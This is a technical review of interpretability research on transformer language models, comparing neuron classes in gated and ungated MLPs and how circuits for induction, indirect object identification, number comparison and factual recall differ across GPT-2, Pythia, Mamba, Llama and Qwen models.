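An ungated GELU neuron has only one input direction and therefore one angle. It can enrich, deplete or write something unrelated, so these three classes have counterparts in GPT-2. The two conditional classes and proportional change have no counterparts there, because they need a second direction to control the first.

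Neuron classes found in both ungated and gated models work somewhat differently in each. For example, the output of an ungated enrichment neuron grows roughly in proportion to its input, while the output of a gated one can grow quadratically.

In most gated neurons, the gate and input weights are nearly at right angles, yet both often detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Suppose a concept lies along $(1,1)$, the gate weights are $(1,0)$ and the input weights are $(0,1)$. The two weight vectors are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. A neuron that used only one of them would respond to half of the plane. A neuron that requires a positive dot product with both responds strongly and positively to only a quarter, so it detects the concept more precisely.

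Most neurons behave less neatly than these descriptions suggest. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons with a clear effect on particular tokens, which they acknowledge is cherry-picking. A gate vector can also detect several things at once, as neuron 9005's does in Gemma 2. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* used a language model to write 40 sentences fitting the description of each part of this gate vector and 40 neutral sentences. The fitting sentences produced higher peak activations than the neutral ones for parts as different as time words and programming terms.

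### The classes by depth

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), OLMo (1B and 7B), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B) and Yi 6B. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers have fewer neurons that write along a direction they read, and those are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

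All 12 models share a broad pattern in which the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. The pattern holds in both Gemma models, so it doesn't depend on SiLU in the gate or on plain pre-norm. But the first layer varies from model to model, and OLMo also has a group of conditional depletion neurons in its middle layers.

The class sizes depend on the cutoff. Two random vectors with a few thousand entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 writes partly along the direction it reads, even though it counts as orthogonal output. Gerstner and Schütze found many such neurons. The medians are safer evidence than the class sizes because they need no cutoff.

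GPT-2 shows nearly the opposite order. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with almost opposite input and output weights sit mostly in the first quarter of the network and are active on a large share of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure, but gating may not be the cause of this difference. Pythia-160M, which uses rotary positions and parallel layers, also has these neurons, so GPT-2's learned positions and sequential layers are unlikely to explain the difference. The missing gate, LayerNorm, training data and model size all remain possible causes.

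### What enrichment neurons do when their gates are closed

A classification by weights leaves out how often each gate is open. When the gate is closed (its value is negative), the neuron still writes a little with its sign reversed. A conditional enrichment neuron then subtracts some of the direction it would add if the gate were open. An ungated neuron cannot reverse itself like this, because $\text{GELU}(z)$ always has the same sign as $z$.

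These small amounts add up over thousands of neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured how strongly an MLP damps what the previous layer wrote. In ten gated models, closed gates supplied 71% to 140% of this damping. A share above 100% means that open gates offset part of it. Setting the closed-gate values in one MLP to zero raised the average cosine between the two layers' writes from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to 0.03 in another.

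This accounts for much of the apparent correction between neighbouring layers. In the six models where the correction was clearest, 55% to 70% of the cancellation would have remained if the next layer had damped what the previous layer wrote only as much as it damps a random direction. So an early layer full of "enrichment" neurons can weaken much of what it reads. Learning what such a layer does on real text requires recording its gate values as well as comparing its weights.

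### Softmax Linear Units

Some researchers have changed the activation function deliberately to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in ungated MLPs with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\text{softmax}(x),$$

which makes the neurons in a layer compete. The vector $(4,0,0,0)$ keeps most of its size and becomes about $(3.8,0,0,0)$. But $(1,1,1,1)$ shrinks to 0.25 in every entry, so the network has an incentive to give each feature its own neuron.

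Replacing the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU) made neurons look more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues trained models with both changes, the largest with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, and tested how interpretable their neurons were in a blind evaluation. An evaluator spent one or two minutes reading the texts that activated a neuron most, and marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

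In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to 60%. At 64 layers, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary model. With 60 neurons from each model, the gap at 64 layers is no larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The added LayerNorm makes the gain harder to interpret. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm also cancels the division inside the softmax:

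$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}(x\odot e^{x}).$$

Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the rest of the network receives the same values with or without that division. Removing it would change only the activations that the evaluators looked at, which came from before the LayerNorm. Part of the gain may therefore come from where they measured the activations rather than from what the model learned.

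The LayerNorm can also enlarge features that SoLU had shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU makes some features clearer while hiding others in small activations. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, since a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active.

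### Closing the gate's positive tail

A change of activation function can also alter how neurons work while hardly affecting performance. SiLU keeps growing for large gate values. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced it with a gate that rises and then falls back to zero:

$$\phi(g)=c_0\,\tanh(g)\,\text{sech}(g).$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant that matches the gate's initial output size to SiLU's. The gate peaks at $g\approx0.88$. Ge and colleagues call the resulting MLP MemGLU. They trained MemGLU and SwiGLU models with the same starting weights and data order, using three seeds at each of two sizes. MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

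Trained SwiGLU models nevertheless depended on large gate values. Ge and colleagues suppressed these values in three ways, without any further training:

| Change to the trained model | Rise in loss, 9M | Rise in loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on positive gate outputs | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gradual weakening | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Complete removal | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The 30-million-parameter models reached the same loss by using their gates differently. In the SwiGLU model, the 5% of gate values above 0.88 supplied 55% of the neurons' total squared activation. In the MemGLU model, the 4% above 0.88 supplied 9%. Ge and colleagues infer that a model adapts during training to whichever gate it has. So even if removing part of a trained model harms its performance, a model trained without that part might not perform worse.

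However, the experiment changes more than the positive tail. MemGLU's gate is symmetric, so a gate value of −0.88 reverses the neuron at full strength, whereas SiLU allows only a weak reversal. Either difference could have changed how the models use their gates. MemGLU's gate is also bounded, so a neuron's activation can grow only in proportion to its input. This rules out the quadratic growth behind massive activations in Llama 2, but nobody has reported whether larger MemGLU models develop massive activations another way.

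### Circuits through single neurons in Llama 3.1

Because only a small share of neurons were universal, Gurnee and colleagues doubted that single neurons are the right unit for explaining most behaviour. But a neuron can help explain one model even if it has no counterpart in another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

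Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers kept about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons and replaced every other MLP neuron's activation with its average, which preserved almost all of this preference. Ablating the 200 instead removed nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained to break activations down into interpretable parts. Gemma 2 gave similar results.

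The method needs a correction for gating. Arora and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, while treating the RMSNorm scale, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants. A gated neuron then becomes a plain product, $h=s\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$ with $s$ constant, and

$$x\cdot\nabla_x h=2h.$$

With $s=1$ and readings of 2 and 3, the neuron's activation is 6, but its inputs receive a total credit of 12, twice as much. Over a path through five gated MLPs, the credit would be 32 times too large, so Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each product. A GELU neuron needs no correction when $\Phi(z)$ is held constant in the same way.

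They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of 257 high-scoring neurons, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

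Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have helped make such small circuits possible, but they did not test an ungated model. The Texas circuit shows one practical effect of gating. Thirteen of its 23 neurons, including the one in layer 23, contribute through negative activations, about as many as one would expect if the sign were arbitrary. Someone who looked only at the texts with the highest positive activations would have misread more than half of the circuit.

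## Circuits compared across released model families

The best-studied circuits in language models consist of attention heads. Researchers have looked in many released models for two of these circuits, one that continues a repeated sequence and one that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Attention heads contain no MLP neurons, so gating can affect these circuits only indirectly, by changing what the heads read from the residual stream.

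### Induction heads

An induction head finds where the current token appeared before and copies the token that came next. This works for any pair of tokens, so the head does not depend on a memorized table of word pairs. To find the earlier match, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that a one-layer model therefore cannot have induction heads.

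Researchers can read both steps of the two-head algorithm off the weights of small attention-only models, but this is much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where grammar and meaning don't help predict the next token. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely. This test shows that the behaviour exists, but to show that a model uses the two-head algorithm, researchers would also have to find the earlier head and ablate it.

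Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of different sizes, trained on different data. Induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by comparing their loss on the 500th token with that on the 50th. The timing fits Trott's finding that 1-back heads, which could carry out the earlier step of induction, emerge in Pythia after about two billion tokens.

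The phenomenon also appears in models with RMSNorm, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models, which have all three components, on random sequences with a repeated pair of tokens. The models' loss on the second token of the pair was 6.3 to 7.4 lower than random guessing would give.

### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, which means completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 logits, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

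To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later components. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 heads of seven types. The main steps are:

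1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Previous-token heads and induction heads together produce a similar signal.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and steer the next heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

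The other two types are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which start copying when the regular name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed vectors for various names through each head's value and output weights. The same name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

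The circuit description leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together made the model unable to do the task. Any effect of gating on this behaviour could therefore lie in computation that the circuit does not describe.

### The same task in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

GPT-2 Medium has the same parts as GPT-2 Small but twice as many layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 Medium and found the same three steps and the same types of head, but at different positions in the network. The name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and in the fifteenth to twentieth of GPT-2 Medium's 24, so they come somewhat earlier relative to the model's depth.

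One type of head also plays a different role in the two models. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which favors "Mary". This head has the largest direct effect of any head on the model's preference for the right name.

Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 Medium a different task, naming the colour of one of several objects listed in the prompt. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both, including the strongest movers. The movers therefore seem to be general copying heads, useful for more than indirect objects, which would make their presence in other models less surprising.

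The Pythia models differ more in architecture, with rotary position embeddings and attention and MLP layers that run in parallel. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the three steps, they measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers, the heads that write the answer. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads took on and lost these roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads compensated.

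Some head types differed. The smallest of these models has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Pythia's copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, suppress the wrong name, much like head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Small, where such heads hurt performance, may therefore be the unusual case.

Pythia and GPT-2 Small must also work out the position of the repeated name in different ways. That position is part of the signal that steers the name movers in GPT-2 Small, and Tigges and colleagues found positional information in Pythia's signal too. But Pythia, unlike GPT-2 Small, adds no position vectors to its residual stream.

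A label that fits an attention head on one kind of sentence may not describe what the head does on others. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also found signs that the AI model behind their automated circuit analysis had memorized published results. An agent that has memorized GPT-2's circuit might report the expected head types in a new model without good evidence for them.

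GPT-2 and Pythia both use LayerNorm and ungated GELU layers, so these replications do not test whether the algorithm survives RMSNorm or SwiGLU. They are good evidence that it survives changes in size, position encoding and the order of sub-layers.

### A model without attention heads

Each layer of Mamba has a short convolution and a state-space component instead of attention heads. The convolution mixes a token with the few tokens just before it, and the state-space component carries a running state from one token to the next. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a version with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Their prompts introduce three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and then repeat two of the names, as in "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model has to supply the third name, and it did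 so about 96% of the time.

Much of the computation for the task passes through layer 39. Its convolution shifts each name one position forward, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. Its running state then carries the names to the last token, the only position where the layer's output matters for the task. To test how the layer represents names, the researchers averaged its input vectors for each name, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. This made the model favour the new name more than 95% of the time.

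The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a sentence, but much less so between those and the two repeated names. Something before layer 39 may distinguish repeated names from new ones, as the duplicate-detection step does in GPT-2, but the model might only be tracking which clause a name is in, because the repeated names always come in the second clause.

The phenomenon therefore survives in Mamba, as does something like the final copying step. The head types do not, because Mamba has no attention heads, and nobody has shown how it excludes the repeated names. The study is a partial analysis of one model, so it does not establish whether the full algorithm is the same.

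### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh also tested the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5, but counted the ablations needed to break the behaviour instead of identifying head types. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect objects, induction and factual recall, ablating the highest-scoring heads one after another until performance fell by 80%. For factual recall, the table gives ablation counts for questions that all three models in a family can answer.

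| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts | Query heads removed per ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | None found | 135 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Venkatesh credits Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, whose shared keys and values create a bottleneck. On this view, large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to interpret than small models without it.

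The last column of the table undermines much of the comparison. Removing one set of shared values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads at once, which is half the attention heads in that layer. Counted in query heads, breaking the indirect-object task takes six or seven removals in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2.5's circuits are more concentrated. A fair test would ablate Qwen2.5's query heads individually, or remove Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven.

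The induction result may hold up better. If each ablation removed a different shared set, the two ablations in Qwen2.5-0.5B covered 14 query heads, still fewer than Pythia's 22 or 28. For the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the number could range from 6 to 42, depending on how many of the ablated heads share a set.

The models also differed in how well they did the indirect-object task before ablation. Pythia-160M preferred the correct name by only 0.29 logits on average, so a drop of 0.23 counted as 80% damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 1.37 logits, and GPT-2 Small reached 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences. Pythia-160M's initial preference was so weak that it is doubtful that the ablations measure a working circuit.

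Venkatesh concludes that Pythia-160M has no working induction circuit, because its loss on the repeated token was 7.7 higher than random guessing would give. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in this model's indirect-object circuit, and Venkatesh's own attention map shows one head in layer 8 with a strong induction pattern. The test sequences or the way he measured the loss may therefore have hidden the model's ability to do induction.

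For factual recall, Pythia had to complete sentences, while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The paper also gives inconsistent ablation counts for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one in its table and one passage but eight in another passage. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. If one ablation is enough in all three models, the number of heads shows no such transition, although the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

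### What breaks when a layer-0 head is removed

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the only ablation that breaks the indirect-object task removes a shared set of values in layer 0. Removing the same values also breaks factual recall, leaving the 1.5B model with an accuracy of 1.7%. The simplest explanation is that this ablation damages the model in general. A layer-0 head could have a specific role in the indirect-object task, since it can detect a repeated name by comparing tokens, but that role would not explain the failure on factual recall, because a prompt about the capital of France contains no repeated name.

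Results from other models make this more plausible. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed layer 0 of Mamba, the model could no longer choose the right name. They then searched for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass task-specific information between tokens for the model to succeed, and 82% of these sets did not include layer 0. Layer 0 seems mostly to transform each token's vector in place, and every later layer depends on the result. Similarly, GPT-2 Small's first MLP is the only MLP whose removal alone hurts the task.

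Venkatesh's method probably makes the damage worse because it sets the shared values to zero, which removes a head's average output along with anything specific to the sentence. Wang and colleagues avoided zeroing because later components may rely on the average, and their early tests with zeros gave noisy results. In layer 0, the residual stream contains only the token embedding, so losing a quarter or half of the attention output could greatly change the first MLP's input.

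As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which caused no damage. This shows that the model can lose some heads without damage, but not that the layer-0 head is specific to these tasks. Ablating the layer-0 head made Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the *wrong* name by 1.03 logits, which suggests a more specific effect, because random damage should bring the preference closer to zero. However, a damaged model might also favour the name that appears twice.

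Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would settle the matter, as would testing whether the ablation breaks induction. Venkatesh ranked heads for induction by where they attend, so that test would have missed the layer-0 head even if induction depends on it. Until someone runs these checks, the layer-0 result is weak evidence for a concentrated circuit.

### Comparing two numbers

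*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compares how six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six answer at least 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers took a pair of prompts with the two numbers swapped, copied one attention head's output from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the copied output fully restores the "Yes" answer. A head's depth is its layer number divided by the model's number of layers.

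| Model | Strongest head | Depth | Score | Next head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The four Qwen models appear to share a circuit. One or two heads, about two thirds of the way through the network, write a signal that separates "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, an earlier head, 20.12, feeds heads 24.5 and 24.7. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and 24.7 to one that promotes "No". Adding or subtracting the main direction of either head's output shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it.

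Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do the task differently, with the work spread over many heads. The scores support this for Gemma 2 but not for Llama 3, whose strongest head stands out from the second-strongest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does.

The evidence that Llama 3 differs is that the signal appears before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues plotted each layer's input vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts separated only after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama 3 they had already separated by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma 2 they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before. But a plot of two directions can miss a signal that lies along a third, so the signal might also be present earlier in the Qwen models than the plots suggest.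 Training a simple classifier on the full vectors would be a stronger test.

Llama 3 also tokenizes the numbers differently. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 use one token per digit, so the first digits of the two numbers are six tokens apart. Llama 3's tokenizer packs several digits into one token and splits a four-digit number into two tokens, so the first digits are only four tokens apart. Llama 3 can often get the answer by comparing two three-digit tokens, while the other models have to combine information from separate digits. That alone could lead to a different circuit or make the answer available earlier. Gemma 2 uses single-digit tokens, as the Qwen models do, so its difference needs another explanation.

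These results also bear on Venkatesh's claim, since all six models use grouped-query attention. If grouped-query attention reliably concentrated circuits, Gemma 2's number-comparison circuit should be concentrated too, but it is the most spread out of the six.

### Separating architecture from everything else

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in almost every design choice, as well as in training data and tokenizer, so grouped-query attention is only one possible explanation for Venkatesh's results. Testing three sizes from each family does not help isolate the cause, because models in the same family share the same design choices. Venkatesh acknowledges that this comparison cannot separate architecture from training, and that doing so would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

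Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use RMSNorm before each sub-layer, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention. If their number-comparison circuits really differ, neither the normalization formula nor gating can be the cause. Possible causes include the tokenizer, the training data, Qwen2.5's biases on queries, keys and values, and instruction tuning, which the Llama 3 model had received and the Qwen2.5 models apparently had not. A difference of the same size between GPT-2 and Llama 3 would therefore not be evidence that RMSNorm or SwiGLU had changed anything.

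Bhardia and colleagues found much the same circuit in Qwen3, which normalizes its queries and keys (QK-norm), and in Qwen2.5, which does not. At least for this task, adding QK-norm does not seem to change how the model computes its answer.

The OLMo 2 family makes it easy to partly test the grouped-query claim. Its 7B and 13B models use multi-head attention and its 32B model uses grouped-query attention, while the normalization and the SwiGLU layers stay the same. The models also differ in size, but Venkatesh claims that attention type matters more. If he is right, the 32B model should have the most concentrated circuits even when one counts individual query heads.

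An experiment could isolate the effect of each component by training models on the same data with the same tokenizer and varying only the normalization formula, gating and attention type. Two options for each give eight designs, and two seeds per design make 16 runs. The models could be small, since Pythia-160M already has the indirect-object circuit. Name movers emerged in the Pythia models after two to eight billion tokens, so training could stop at ten billion. Each run would take about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly a day on one data-centre GPU. The analysis would have to use the same prompts and ablate individual query heads in every model, and compare the differences between designs with the differences between seeds.

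A limited literature search found no study that compares circuits in language models differing only in normalization or only in gating. The closest material is Sun and colleagues' set of seven-billion-parameter models. They give two figures for the amount of training data, and even the lower one, ten billion tokens per model, should be enough for induction heads and name movers to form. Anyone with the weights could look for both circuits without training a new model, but each design has only one seed, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

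## Factual recall and rhyme planning: two replications with different results

Researchers have re-tested two well-known explanations directly on newer open models. One is that GPT-2 looks up a fact in its MLPs while it processes the last token of the subject's name. The other is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, chooses a rhyme word before it starts writing the line that ends with it.

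### How causal tracing located facts in GPT-2

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". To find where the network retrieves such facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store every activation.
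2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set one activation, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

The activation's indirect effect is

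$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer}).$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 30% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 14% after restoring one activation, restoring it recovers 9 of the 25 lost percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last subject token regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

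Restoring the stream in an early layer also gives every later MLP at that token a cleaner input. To test whether the recovery depends on those MLPs, the researchers froze their outputs at the corrupted values while restoring the stream. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then lost its effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead made no such difference.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token, and that later attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. When they edited one MLP's output matrix to change a fact, the model gave the new answer in 99.8% of tests. This is weaker evidence of where the original fact was stored than it seems, because fine-tuning a single layer worked in 99.6% of tests, and a layer that can be changed to produce a new fact may not have stored the old one.

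*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023) added to this account by showing that MLPs in the lower layers write many attributes into the subject's vector, and that attention later extracts the one that completes the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-J and located the critical MLPs in layers 3 to 8. It also described a preparatory step in which early attention gathers the tokens of a name into one vector at the name's last token. Restoring this early attention had a strong effect in GPT-J, but severing attention changed little.

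### The same tests on 17 models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran three tests on five GPT models, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models further on the output of its R1 model. The researchers used 100 prompts that the models completed correctly, and looked at the last token of the subject in each.

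Restoring activations gave the expected result in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, where the early MLPs had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and its distilled version, early attention had a large effect, mostly in the fourth layer.

Severing gave different results. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

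| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen2.5 depends on its MLPs more than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing doesn't fully block attention, because information can take other routes between tokens. So they added a knockout test, which zeroes all attention outputs or all MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs lowered the count sharply in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the two Qwen models, knocking out early attention also lowered it sharply.

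The paper's headline is that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention, but its own results are less tidy:

- Across the Qwen2.5 family, restoring either early attention or early MLPs had a clear effect.
- Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the GPT models. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, yet knocking out early attention caused a clear drop.
- GPT-2 Large showed a strong effect of early attention, unlike the other GPT-2 sizes, which have the same design.
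- The distilled Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results, and the distilled Qwen 14B used both attention and MLPs.

The knockout test is also weak evidence of where a model stores facts. It measures whether the output relates to the subject, and a model with damaged early layers would probably fail regardless of where it stores its facts. The same doubt applies to the head removals that broke factual recall in Qwen2.5.

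The restoring and severing results may be compatible. Suppose that early attention prepares the subject's vector and the MLPs then use it to look up the fact. Restoring the attention output would give the MLPs a good input and bring back the answer. Once the stream has been restored, severing attention would do little because the preparation is complete, whereas severing the MLPs would remove the lookup. Qwen2.5 shows this pattern, which Meng and colleagues had also reported for GPT-J, a model with LayerNorm and ungated GELU layers. On this reading, Qwen2.5 uses the same algorithm as GPT-J but does more of the preparation in a single attention layer.

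### What could separate Qwen from Llama

Llama 3.1 8B lacks the Qwen pattern so, as with number comparison, the parts that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 share, including RMSNorm and SwiGLU, cannot be enough to explain the difference. GPT-2 Large shows strong early attention without RMSNorm or SwiGLU, so that attention does not require either one.

Choe and colleagues checked several other properties, and none matched the pattern of results. Qwen2.5 1.5B has narrower MLPs than Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen2.5 14B, whose MLPs are nearly the same width as Llama's, still shows the Qwen pattern. The small Qwen model has fewer attention heads in total than Llama, and the large one has more. Vocabulary size doesn't separate the groups well either, since Llama 3's is much closer to Qwen2.5's than to GPT-2's.

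One difference that they did not examine is that Qwen2.5 adds biases $b_q$ and $b_k$ to its queries and keys. With rotary positions, these contribute a term to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$,

$$(R_i b_q)\cdot(R_j b_k)=b_q^\top R_{j-i}\,b_k,$$

where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. The term depends only on the distance between the tokens, so an early head could attend to the preceding token whatever it is. That would make it easy to collect the parts of a name. GPT-J also has rotary positions, and its LayerNorm biases have the same effect once folded into the weights.

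A further experiment counts against this explanation. When Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects, the early-attention effect remained in Qwen2.5 1.5B, although there were no parts to collect. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the noise doesn't affect tokens before the subject. It can reach attention at the subject's position only through that token's own query, key and value, which suggests that early attention also processes the token itself. Repeating the tests on Qwen3, which dropped the biases, would help, although Qwen3 also added QK-norm.

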